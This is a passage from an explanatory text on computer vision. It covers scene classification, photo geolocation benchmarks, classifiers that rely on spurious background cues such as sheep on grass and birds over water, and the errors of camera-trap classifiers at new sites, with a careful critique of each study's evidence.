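These figures are lower than ImageNet scores partly because scenes are harder to separate than objects such as herons and sheep. A field turns into a forest gradually, and a photo taken at the edge shows both. Workers had the same difficulty as the networks, putting canyons and buttes into "mountain" and confusing "pond" with "lake". The team merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, and for 53 other confusing pairs it asked workers to choose between the two names or reject both. That makes the labels more consistent,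 but some categories still overlap, since a photo of a volcano also shows a mountain. Zhou and colleagues write that top-1 accuracy "might be an ill-defined measure" for many scene categories, because different observers would name the same place differently and all be right.

The team also put a classifier online and asked visitors whether its answers were right. According to 9,925 replies, one of the top five answers was right about 72% of the time. The same type of network, trained on an older version of Places with 205 categories, had scored 81% on its test set. The visitors who replied weren't a random sample, so the 9-point gap is only a rough measure of the drop. Some of the drop is probably due to visitors uploading pictures that weren't of places.

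A scene classifier would be a poor detector of national parks even if it labelled every scene correctly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 photos come from national parks, and that wild landscape appears in 70% of these and 10% of the rest. A perfect classifier for wild landscape would flag 140 park photos and 980 others, a precision of 12.5%. It would also miss the 60 park photos that show car parks, cabins and meals.

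### Objects that nobody labelled

The labels in Places name only the scene. A training photo may be labelled "bedroom", but nothing tells the program that the photo contains a bed or where the bed is. In an earlier paper, the same group studied what a network learns from such labels by comparing two networks of the same design, one trained on 2.4 million photos with 205 scene labels and the other on ImageNet (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*).

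They first took a photo that the scene network classified correctly and had a program remove pieces one at a time, always choosing the piece whose removal lowered the correct category's score the least, until the network misclassified the photo. What remained was roughly the minimum needed for a correct classification. In photos where people had already outlined every object, what remained of bedroom scenes included the bed 87% of the time, the wall 28% and the window 21%. For bookstores, it included a bookcase 96% of the time.

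In the second method, the team studied single units, the pattern detectors inside the network. For each unit, they picked the photos that produced the highest output from a set of about 200,000. They covered part of each photo with a patch 11 pixels square, moved the patch to about 5,000 positions, and measured how much the unit's output changed. Large changes marked the region that the unit depended on. In the last convolutional layer, this region averaged about 72 pixels wide, although the network's design allows a unit there to use a square 195 pixels wide.

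Mechanical Turk workers then saw 60 of these regions for each unit. They named what the regions had in common, marked those that didn't fit, and classified the theme as a colour, a texture, a surface, a part of an object, an object or a scene. Many units in the scene network's last convolutional layer matched objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different kind. There were more object units than in the ImageNet network, although only ImageNet's labels name objects.

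The objects with the most units were mainly those that help tell scenes apart. Across object types, the number of units correlated more strongly with how often the object was the best clue to a scene category (0.84) than with how common the object was in the photos (0.54).

This doesn't mean that the network recognises a scene by listing its objects. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues say they can't rule out textures or other features working alongside the objects. Their workers also saw only the photos that gave each unit its highest output, and a unit that responds most strongly to tents may respond fairly strongly to many other things.

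Still, the finding makes some errors easier to understand. One failure shown in *Places* is a photo of people camping in a junkyard, which the network labelled "campsite" with 31% confidence. When the team generated artificial images to give "campsite" the highest possible score, they got tents surrounded by something like forest. A network that relies on tents will usually be right, because tents are usually found at campsites.

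### Turning the map into categories

Recognising a canyon or a tent doesn't identify a particular park, so a program needs to estimate where the photo was taken. Many photos fit several places, which is a problem for a network trained to output a single latitude and longitude. A fjord, for example, could be in Norway or New Zealand. A network trained to minimise the squared distance between its guess and the true location would do best, on average, by guessing a wrong point somewhere between them.

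PlaNet, built mostly at Google, avoids this by treating geolocation as classification. The program projects the earth's surface onto the six faces of a cube and treats each face as a square cell. It keeps splitting any cell with more than 10,000 training photos into four, then discards cells with fewer than 50. The remaining 26,263 cells, small in cities and huge in empty regions, are the categories. The network ends in a softmax over the cells, so a fjord photo can get high scores in both Norway and New Zealand. PlaNet's guess is the centre of the highest-scoring cell.

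The team trained it on 91 million photos with coordinates from all over the web. On 2.3 million Flickr photos, which they had not filtered for useful clues, it placed 10.1% within 25 km and 28.4% within 750 km. They also sorted a much smaller test set of 237 photos by type and measured the median error, the distance that half of the guesses stay within:

| Type of photo | PlaNet's median error |
|---|---|
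| Natural landmark, such as the Grand Canyon | 61 km |
| Landmark building | 75 km |
| City scene without a landmark | 213 km |
| Natural scene without a landmark | 1,803 km |

With so few photos of each type, the exact distances are unreliable, but a thirtyfold difference between famous and ordinary nature is unlikely to be due to chance. To see what the network used in a photo of the Grand Canyon, the team slid a grey box over it. Confidence in the right location fell most when the box covered the distinctive rock formation. The network therefore depended on the rocks, but this test can't show whether it used them as a type of landform found in northern Arizona or as the outline of a particular view in thousands of training photos.

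PlaNet did much better with whole albums. Weyand and colleagues trained a second network that processes an album's photos in order and can use one to help place the next. On albums from Google+, the share of photos placed within 25 km of their true location rose from 20.3% to 42.1%. The heron in the marsh may be impossible to place alone, but if the previous photo shows a famous waterfall, the network can use it to work out which park the heron is probably in. The same method can fill in missing coordinates when only some of the files lack them.

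### What PIGEON changed

Seven years later, in *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) kept the cells but drew them along the borders of countries and administrative districts, because road markings and signs tend to change there and district boundaries often follow rivers and mountain ranges. They also started from CLIP and trained it further on synthetic captions describing each photo's region, its climate and the side of the road people drive on.

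Another change was to the penalty. PlaNet's training treated the cell next door as just as wrong as one on another continent. In PIGEON, a cell $i$ gets a target value of

$$y_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i - d_{\text{true}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance in kilometres from the photo's real location to the centre of cell $i$, $d_{\text{true}}$ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell, and $\tau$ is 75. The correct cell gets 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away gets 0.37, and one 750 km farther away gets 0.00005. Near misses therefore cost less in training. Finally, instead of guessing the centre of a cell, the program looks for the training photos in the best few cells whose feature vectors are closest to the new photo's, and returns the location of one of them.

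PIGEON takes four Street View images that together cover the whole view around a point. Its median error was 44 km, and it won all six games against a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a Street View image was taken. For ordinary single photos, the team trained a related model, PIGEOTTO, on 4.2 million Flickr photos and 340,579 photos of landmarks.

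The paper's most useful finding for parks is that most locations in four standard test sets also appear in the Flickr training photos. Haas and colleagues counted two photos as the same place if they were less than 100 metres apart, and found that only 23 to 42% of the locations in those sets were new. In a fifth set, GWS15k, 92% were new. The table compares PIGEOTTO with GeoDecoder, the strongest earlier system on most of these tests, on GWS15k and on IM2GPS3k, one of the four standard sets.

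| System | Test set | Within 25 km | Within 750 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDecoder | IM2GPS3k | 33.5% | 61.0% | 76.1% |
| GeoDecoder | GWS15k | 1.5% | 26.9% | 50.5% |
| PIGEOTTO | IM2GPS3k | 36.7% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
| PIGEOTTO | GWS15k | 9.2% | 65.7% | 85.1% |

On new places, PIGEOTTO found the right part of the world about as often as before but the right city only a quarter as often. This would be expected if it gets the region from general features, such as vegetation and architecture, and the exact spot from training photos taken nearby. But the tests differed in more than their locations. GWS15k consists of Street View images, which PIGEOTTO had never trained on, and an image of a random stretch of road has fewer clues than a photo somebody chose to take.

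Specialised systems have since begun to drop the cells. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) generates coordinates directly, so cell size no longer limits its precision.

### Current vision-language models

Chat models that accept images can geolocate photos without special training, and the better ones beat the specialised systems of 2023. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) compared several of them on IM2GPS3k and on PAVED, the paper's own set of 2,524 street-level photos from places where people had checked in on the app Foursquare. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (April 2026) also used IM2GPS3k.

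| Model | Test set | Published | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGEOTTO | IM2GPS3k | 2023 | 36.7% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | IM2GPS3k | April 2026 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | IM2GPS3k | April 2026 | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | IM2GPS3k | August 2026 | 51.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | IM2GPS3k | August 2026 | 56.5% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | PAVED | August 2026 | 39.4% | 67.5% |
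| Gemini 3.0 Flash | PAVED | August 2026 | 54.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | PAVED | August 2026 | 57.5% | 77.2% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash has two very different scores on the same test set. In the April test, raising the allowed error from 25 km to 2,000 km increased its score only from 20.7% to 29.2%. Wrong guesses would fall within 2,000 km fairly often, so most of the failures were probably refusals or replies that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, the April score is a poor measure of how well the model can locate a photo, and a gap of a few points between scores in two papers is no evidence of a difference in that ability.

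Averages can also mislead. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested models that could look around and move before guessing the location. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 688 km for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 996 km for the human reference. But GPT-5 Mini had a mean error of 900 km, which was lower than Gemini's. Half of Gemini's guesses were within 5 km, but enough of the others were on or near the wrong continent to push its mean above 900 km.

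A 25 km radius is generous for judging whether a photo was taken inside a national park. GPT-5.5 placed 35.4% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 2 km and 19.2% within 500 metres, so its guess for a photo taken near a park boundary would often fall on the wrong side. PAVED is even less informative about parks, because its team picked photos with clear clues, mainly of shopping areas, streets and residential districts.

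### Landforms or famous views

The evidence suggests that current models can, to some extent, both use landforms and vegetation to locate a photograph and recognise well-known views, but that most of their precision comes from recognisable things. A model that relies on well-known views would do well at a famous overlook and badly a few kilometres down the trail, while one that uses landforms and vegetation should do reasonably well even in a valley that few people have photographed.

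*From Pixels to Places* (2025) used logistic regression to relate accuracy to what was in each photo. Nearly all the models it tested did better on urban scenes and on photos with a distinctive landmark, and worse on rural and natural scenes. The landmark labels came from the models themselves, which is a weakness. One model reported a landmark in 99.67% of the photos, compared with 41.77% for the others.

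A more direct test is to hide the landmark. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, had a detection program find the landmark in each photo, and then gave a vision-language model the whole photo, the photo with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone. Take the copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. The model gives "Paris" for the tower alone. Say that it gives Paris 60% and Las Vegas 20% for the whole photo, and Paris 6% and Las Vegas 50% once the tower is masked. The team's first measure, bias intensity, is the fall in the logarithm of the Paris probability:

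$$\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.06 = 2.3$$

The other, bias harmfulness, is how much the true answer gains on the false one when the landmark disappears:

$$(\ln 0.50 - \ln 0.06) - (\ln 0.20 - \ln 0.60) = 3.2$$

A positive value means the model would have done better without the tower. The team collected 3,000 photos that scored high on both measures, including some where the misleading feature was a landform. Most models named the right city for fewer than 20% of these photos, while the team's own system, trained to use several clues, reached 27%. Because the team chose photos with misleading landmarks, the scores don't measure how often landmarks mislead models in an ordinary album, but they show that the models often rely on one striking object even when the rest of the picture points to another place.

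None of these tests shows whether models locate wild places from the landscape itself or from similar photos in their training data. IM2GPS3k has been public since 2017, so the newer models' training data may include its photos, or others from the same spots. A better test would use new photos from a few dozen parks, half from the standard viewpoints and half from random points a few kilometres away, and compare the errors within each park. If a model relies on the landscape, its errors should be fairly similar for the two halves.

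### Where photographers don't go

Training photos come from where people take and share pictures. In YFCC100M, the only cities where more than 10,000 users took photos were London, Paris, Tokyo, New York, San Francisco and Hong Kong. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a subset of Google Landmarks, which also supplied PIGEOTTO's landmark photos. More than 67% of the subset came from Europe, and 1.1% came from Africa.

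Captions add to the imbalance. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined the captions in three large collections used to train vision-language models. South American countries made up 26.4% of country mentions in Spanish captions but only 1.8% in English ones, so a developer who keeps only English captions loses much of the data on South America.

Accuracy follows a similar pattern. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,200 images and found accuracy 12.5% lower in less developed regions than in developed ones, and 17.0% lower in sparsely populated areas than in densely populated ones. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models on 810 images and found scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites earlier work in which guesses for African photos tended towards richer countries, and other work in which models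 named well-known cities too often.

*Textual Supervision* reports a result that seems to point the other way. Proximity error, the share of candidate locations closer to the truth than the model's guess, is surprisingly low for Africa and South America. The paper concludes that the models' guesses at least fall in the right part of the world. But if few of the candidates are in Africa, few can be closer to an African photo than even a poor guess, so the measure may make the models look more accurate than they are where data is scarce.

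Population doesn't reliably predict how many photos exist of a national park. Hardly anyone lives at the Grand Canyon, but visitors have photographed its main viewpoints from many angles. A remote park in central Africa has few residents and few photos. PlaNet left any area with fewer than 50 training photos off its map, so it could never give that area as an answer. Newer models have no such rule and can name any place on earth, but they may still mistake a little-known gorge for a famous one.

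## Sheep seen in empty fields: labels decided by the background

In 2018, the optics researcher Janelle Shane gave Microsoft Azure's image-recognition service some photos of green, treeless hillsides, and it tagged them as containing sheep. On her blog, AI Weirdness, Shane writes that she zoomed in on one photo and "inspected every speck" without finding any sheep, and that the service added the tag every time she tried this type of landscape.

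Real sheep in unusual places were mislabelled. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, and sheep in someone's arms or on a leash as dogs. Goats in trees were labelled as birds. The post, which Nautilus also published as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), links to a Twitter thread with many more examples. Shane used a second captioning program, NeuralTalk2, for most of the thread.

A single empty hillside tagged "sheep" proves that the service can make this mistake. The trials can't show how often it does, because Shane picked the examples and didn't count the photos that either program labelled correctly. She used two programs, and it's unclear which of them made some of the mistakes. Many of the photos also differ from an ordinary sheep photo in more than the background. A lamb in someone's arms is in a different pose and partly hidden. A sheep that a farmer had painted orange, which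 was labelled as a flower, has changed colour, while the field may be unchanged. Shane's explanation was that the programs had learned from their training photos to associate sheep with grass. That is plausible, but she doesn't examine any training photos in her post.

### How grass becomes evidence of sheep

The scene network from the previous section learned to detect tents from labels that named only campsites. Similarly, a network can learn about scenery from labels that name only an animal, because the labels don't mark which pixels show the animal. A spurious cue is a feature, such as a green field, that tends to appear with a category in the training photos but isn't part of it.

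Suppose a training set has 10,000 photos, of which 900 show sheep on grass, 100 show sheep elsewhere, 300 show grass without sheep, and 8,700 show neither. A program that answers "sheep" whenever there is grass makes 400 mistakes, for an accuracy of 96%. If it gives probabilities instead (75% with grass and 1.1% without), its average training penalty is 0.12. A program that gave every photo a 10% probability, the overall share of photos with sheep, would have a penalty of 0.33. A network can therefore remove more than 60% of the penalty by detecting grass, before it has learned anything about sheep.

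Suppose the network also learns a rough wool detector. It responds to only 40% of the sheep photos, because many flocks are distant specks, and to 2% of the photos without sheep, whatever the background.

| What the network detects | Photos with sheep | Photos without sheep | Share with sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and wool | 360 | 6 | 98.4% |
| Grass only | 540 | 294 | 64.7% |
| Wool only | 40 | 174 | 18.7% |
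| Neither | 60 | 8,526 | 0.7% |

With a cut-off of 50%, this network labels an empty field as sheep and a woolly animal in a kitchen as not sheep, the two mistakes in Shane's examples. But its probabilities are exactly right for the training photos and for any test set with the same mix. The wool detector hasn't changed any of the yes/no answers, so accuracy is still 96%.

Classifiers also make the reverse mistake, missing an animal because its usual surroundings are absent. This mistake is so well known that *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) refers to it in passing as the cow on the beach. To measure how much real classifiers depend on backgrounds, researchers need to change the background without changing the animal.

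### Swapping the backgrounds

For *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut up ImageNet photos. They sorted part of the collection into nine broad categories, such as bird, dog, fish and insect, with 450 test photos in each.

They first trained networks on backgrounds alone, replacing a rectangle around each object with a repeated strip of its surroundings. These networks classified about 40 to 50% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Part of this accuracy may come from the size of the rectangle, because a network trained only on objects against a black background still classified about 23% of the background pictures correctly.

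For the main test, a program cut out each object along its outline and pasted it onto a background from another photo. The new background came either from the same category, such as a bird on the background of another bird photo, or from a random category. Both versions show traces of the cutting, such as rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's category. When trained on the nine categories, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. Accuracy dropped by 13 to 22 points across all the networks trained on these categories, and by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the second group's drop was smaller. Training on finer categories helped a little, and adding more photos of the same categories made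 almost no difference.

A random background is sometimes harmless. The team searched for the worst ones and found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network label them with the background's category. One insect background had this effect on 52% of the objects that weren't insects. The 87.5% figure comes from trying very many combinations, so it is weak evidence of how often a photographer would encounter such a pair.

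The team also estimated that about 35% of the test photos "require" their background, meaning that the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. This probably overstates how many photos need their original background, because a random background can mislead the network as well as remove useful clues.

A network trained on the random combinations, where the background gives no information about the category, was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the original photos. It got only 15% right from backgrounds alone. This is good evidence that networks learn to depend on the background from the pairings of objects and backgrounds in their training photos. But the network trained on random combinations was less accurate on ordinary photos, where the background does help.

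Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used a scale of category similarity instead of the two options "same" and "random". A classifier's weights for similar-looking categories tend to be similar, so "hen" is close to other birds. They averaged these similarities over ten classifiers and, for each of 1,137 backgrounds, ranked the objects from the closest category to the farthest. They then pasted the objects into the backgrounds and tested 35 models, including CLIP. Every model's accuracy fell steadily with distance, by about 9 to 19 points in total.

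Nature scenes accounted for most of the decline. On backgrounds from human settings, accuracy more often rose with distance. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike, so they go with a narrower range of objects. If so, background errors should be most common in outdoor photos. The decline depends on measuring distance by how classifiers separate the categories, since distances taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings, gave a different curve.

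With the objects removed, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, although there were 1,000 categories to choose from. This figure may be too high because the team used software to paint over the objects. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such software because it may have learned, for example, to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. In the newer study, a person supervised the painting and should have caught whole insects, but perhaps not subtler traces.

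The study also examined a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into a grid of patches and combines what it computes for each. In some failures, the final answer was wrong even though many patches matched the object's category. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, measured on the same images used to develop the method. Re-ranking can't fix most of the decline, because in most of the extra errors at large distances hardly any patches matched the object.

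### Waterbirds and the worst group

An average score can hide this problem when few test photos break the usual pattern. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measures it with a dataset called Waterbirds, made by pasting birds cut from photos onto scenes from the Places dataset. The water scenes were oceans and lakes, and the land scenes were two kinds of forest. The classifier had to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

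Bird type and background together make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training pictures, and waterbirds on land are 1.2% of those, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

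The network had classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56. It had apparently memorised these exceptions without learning enough about waterbirds to recognise new ones on land. That also limits the most direct remedy, which is to train for the worst group. Standard training lowers the average penalty over all pictures. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, tries to lower

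$$\max_g L_g$$

where $L_g$ is the average penalty in group $g$. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's penalty is high, so pictures from that group change the network more. But once a network has memorised everything, every $L_g$ is close to zero and there is no worst group left to work on. Group DRO alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%, and on a similar test with photos of celebrities it made no difference.

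The method worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%. With standard training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because a network that can't memorise the exceptions and is trained for average performance does best by sacrificing accuracy on them.

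Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To allow for this, the team changed the quantity to

$$\max_g \left( L_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen by trial. With $C$ at 2, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so training keeps working on the small group after its penalty has fallen below the others. This brought worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

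The team then compared three methods, tuning the settings of each:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Drawing equally from the four groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the gain came from showing the network the rare groups as often as the common ones. But on a language task in the same paper, this equal sampling did slightly worse than standard training, while group DRO still helped.

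Both remedies require someone to know beforehand that the background is the problem and to record the background of every training picture. The team also tuned the settings on pictures in which each type of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. Someone with only the original lopsided collection would have very few pictures of waterbirds on land to tune with.

### Photos of animals in unusual places

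CLIP's 400 million training pairs should include more birds in more places than a smaller dataset would. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP had not trained on the Waterbirds pictures, most of which show birds on their usual background, so its dependence on the background must come from its web data, unless the pasting made some combinations of bird and background more confusing than others.

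*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) avoids pasting animals onto new backgrounds by using photos from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. The team labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one small CLIP model on the photos. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The team kept only animals for which the two differed by more than 5 percentage points. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photos. The same CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

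Since the team used this model's mistakes to choose the groups, its own drop is bound to be large. The results for other CLIP models are fairer:

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (used to choose the groups) | LAION400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| Small | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| Large | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| Large | LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
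| Large | DataComp1B (more carefully filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Very large | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and cleaner data reduce the problem, while more data alone doesn't. The better models make fewer mistakes on both sets of photos, and their accuracy drops by fewer points from the easy photos to the hard ones. But in every row, including the best, errors are still between 1.8 and 2.0 times as common on the hard photos, which have unusual backgrounds, as on the easy ones.

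Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops on CounterAnimal than CLIP models. This is only weak evidence that the ImageNet networks depend less on backgrounds, because the test uses photos that a CLIP model did poorly on. A test built from the known weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers would tend to favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) used 50 such weaknesses along with others found in CLIP, and CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers in that test.

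A more serious objection is that the two groups differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded and may be behind a branch. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these causes. They hid one region of a photo at a time from CLIP and measured how much the similarity to the predicted category fell. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the regions that caused the largest falls lay outside the animal. The background accounted for 6.2% of the mistakes on the easy photos and 7.3% on the hard ones, although CLIP made far more mistakes on the hard ones. In most of its mistakes, CLIP confused similar-looking animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

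*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its method separates the object from the background before classification, which should close the gap if the background causes it. For two of the strongest CLIP models, gaps of around 10 and 6 points remained.

However, the 6 to 7% probably underestimates the background's influence. CLIP can choose between two categories on a difference in similarity of 0.03. If the animal contributes most of the similarity to both "jaguar" and "cheetah", and the grassland adds a little to "cheetah", the background decides the answer. The method would count that as a confusion between similar animals.

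Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photos. Three categories hardly changed, while three others lost more than 50 points. The editing model can alter the object as well as its surroundings, so the drop may overstate how much CLIP depends on the background. Real photos avoid this problem, but the object also differs from one photo to the next. We can be fairly confident that backgrounds change CLIP's answers, but much less confident in any single estimate of how often.

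### Chat models and objects that aren't there

Shane's examples were false reports of sheep in empty fields, while most of the experiments above measure the opposite mistake, failing to recognise something that is there. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured both mistakes in chat models that accept images. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. For each of these cues, a detection program ranked photos by how clearly the cue appeared. The team then asked the chat models, in three different wordings, whether they could see the object, and compared the answers for photos at the top of the ranking with those for photos at the bottom.

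The table gives the share of "yes" answers for photos that did not contain the object, averaged over the object categories.

| Model | ImageNet photos with cue | ImageNet photos without cue | COCO photos with cue | COCO photos without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
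| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The cue made false reports about 5 to 26 times as common. LLaVA's strongest cue for birds was a bird feeder. The models also missed more real objects when the cue was absent. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini found 88.0% of the objects in photos with the strongest cue and 67.6% in photos without it. Qwen3.5 found 96.9% with the cue and 86.4% without it.

These rates are for the single worst cue in each category, so a typical photo would produce fewer false reports. Choosing the largest of up to 32 differences also exaggerates the effect somewhat by chance, though the team found the differences significant against a random baseline. Missing labels may add to the COCO figures, because a correct report of an unmarked object counts as false, and an unmarked hydrant is more likely in a street than in a living room. The team dropped keyboards, dining tables and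 sports balls because annotators had often left them unmarked.

The newest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, is a small open model from February 2026. The results show that small open models still had the problem, but the largest current models may do better.

Rewording the prompt did not reliably reduce these errors. Telling the models to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised LLaVA's rate of false reports in photos with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking it to describe the photo first lowered the rate to 5.6%, but it then found only 72.0% of the real objects in photos without the cue, down from 85.2%. Much of the improvement may therefore just come from the model being more likely to answer "no", whether or not the object is there.

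Wording has limited effect partly because the association between an object and its usual cues exists before any text comes in. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple yes/no classifiers on the output of an image network alone, and these were also about 6 points more accurate when the usual cues were present, much like Qwen2-VL. In another experiment, they removed the parts of the photo that contained the object before the image network could process them. Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 35.3% of COCO photos with strong cues and 15.1% of those without. The removed parts leave a gap roughly the shape of the object, which may reveal what it was, but that wouldn't explain why the rate more than doubled with strong cues.

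### When the background is good evidence

People also use backgrounds to recognise objects, so it isn't necessarily a fault when classifiers do. A white dot is probably a sheep if it is on a distant hillside and a swan if it is on a lake. Xiao and colleagues accept that context may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points when they put objects on plain backgrounds, but some of that loss is reasonable because the models had less information.

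The sheep example shows when relying on the background stops being reasonable. The 18.7% for a woolly animal without grass is the right probability for a program with such a poor wool detector. If a better detector responded to 99% of sheep photos and 0.1% of the others, the probability of a sheep would be 91.9% for a woolly animal without grass and 2.9% for an empty field. The training photos and the weight given to grass as evidence would be the same, but a clear view of the animal would now outweigh the background. If a person can see at once that the animal in a kitchen is a sheep but the classifier answers "cat", the classifier is extracting too little information from the animal's appearance.

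Even with a poor detector, the background is good evidence only while grass and sheep appear together as often as they did in training. Suppose a hillwalker photographs 1,000 fields, of which 20 contain sheep. The program with the rough wool detector reports sheep in all 1,000, so its precision is 2%. When it detects no wool in a field, it gives a 64.7% probability of sheep, but the correct figure for this walker is 1.2%. Someone who knew how common sheep were in the walker's fields could correct the probabilities by reweighting, as in the bird example in the first section, but would need separate figures for photos with and without grass. Moving a wildlife camera to a new site can change the frequencies in the same way.

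How a classifier should use context also depends on the task. One of Shane's photos was taken near sheep, but none were in the frame. "Sheep" was a good guess about the place, but it was the wrong tag because someone who searches their photos for sheep wants to see one. For a birdwatcher looking for photos of a gull that a storm has blown into a forest, worst-group accuracy is a better guide than average accuracy, because a classifier that relies on the background gets those photos wrong.

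## Wildlife cameras moved to new places

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix to a tree or post and leave for months. Heat or movement triggers it to take a single photo or a short burst. Camera traps are well suited to measuring how much a classifier depends on the background behind an animal, because they avoid two weaknesses of the experiments in the previous section. The animal really was there, so the photo has no pasted edges, and no photographer picked the subject or waited for a good pose. Each camera's background also stays nearly constant, apart from changes in light, weather and season. Researchers can therefore train a classifier on photos from some cameras and test it on photos from others in the same region, where the same species walk past.

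*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) introduced this experiment. It opens with photos of cows and the labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, gave them. Clarifai labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Another seaside photo got "mammal" but not "cow". "Cow" may have been sixth on the list, though. Like Shane's sheep, a few chosen photos can't show how often the mistake happens, but the camera-trap photos made it possible to count.

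### Ten known sites and nine new ones

The team used 57,868 images from 20 randomly chosen camera sites in the American Southwest. Experts had sorted them into 15 categories, such as "coyote", "bobcat" and "bird", or marked them as empty. Workers on Mechanical Turk then drew a box around each animal.

The team used nine sites only for the new-site test and one only for tuning. At the other ten, it trained on photos from even days and tested on photos from odd days. Both tests therefore used photos left out of training, and they differed in whether the sites were familiar. Alternating the days kept the seasons the same in training and testing, so that changes in vegetation wouldn't affect the comparison.

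The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives its error rate, excluding empty images. In the rows for bursts, the network's most confident answer serves as its answer for the whole burst.

| Input | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Whole image, by burst | 17.7% | 34.53% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
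| Cropped animal, by burst | 7.06% | 15.77% |

In every row, errors were about twice as common at new sites. The two tests had a similar overall mix of species, so harder species at the new sites probably don't explain the difference.

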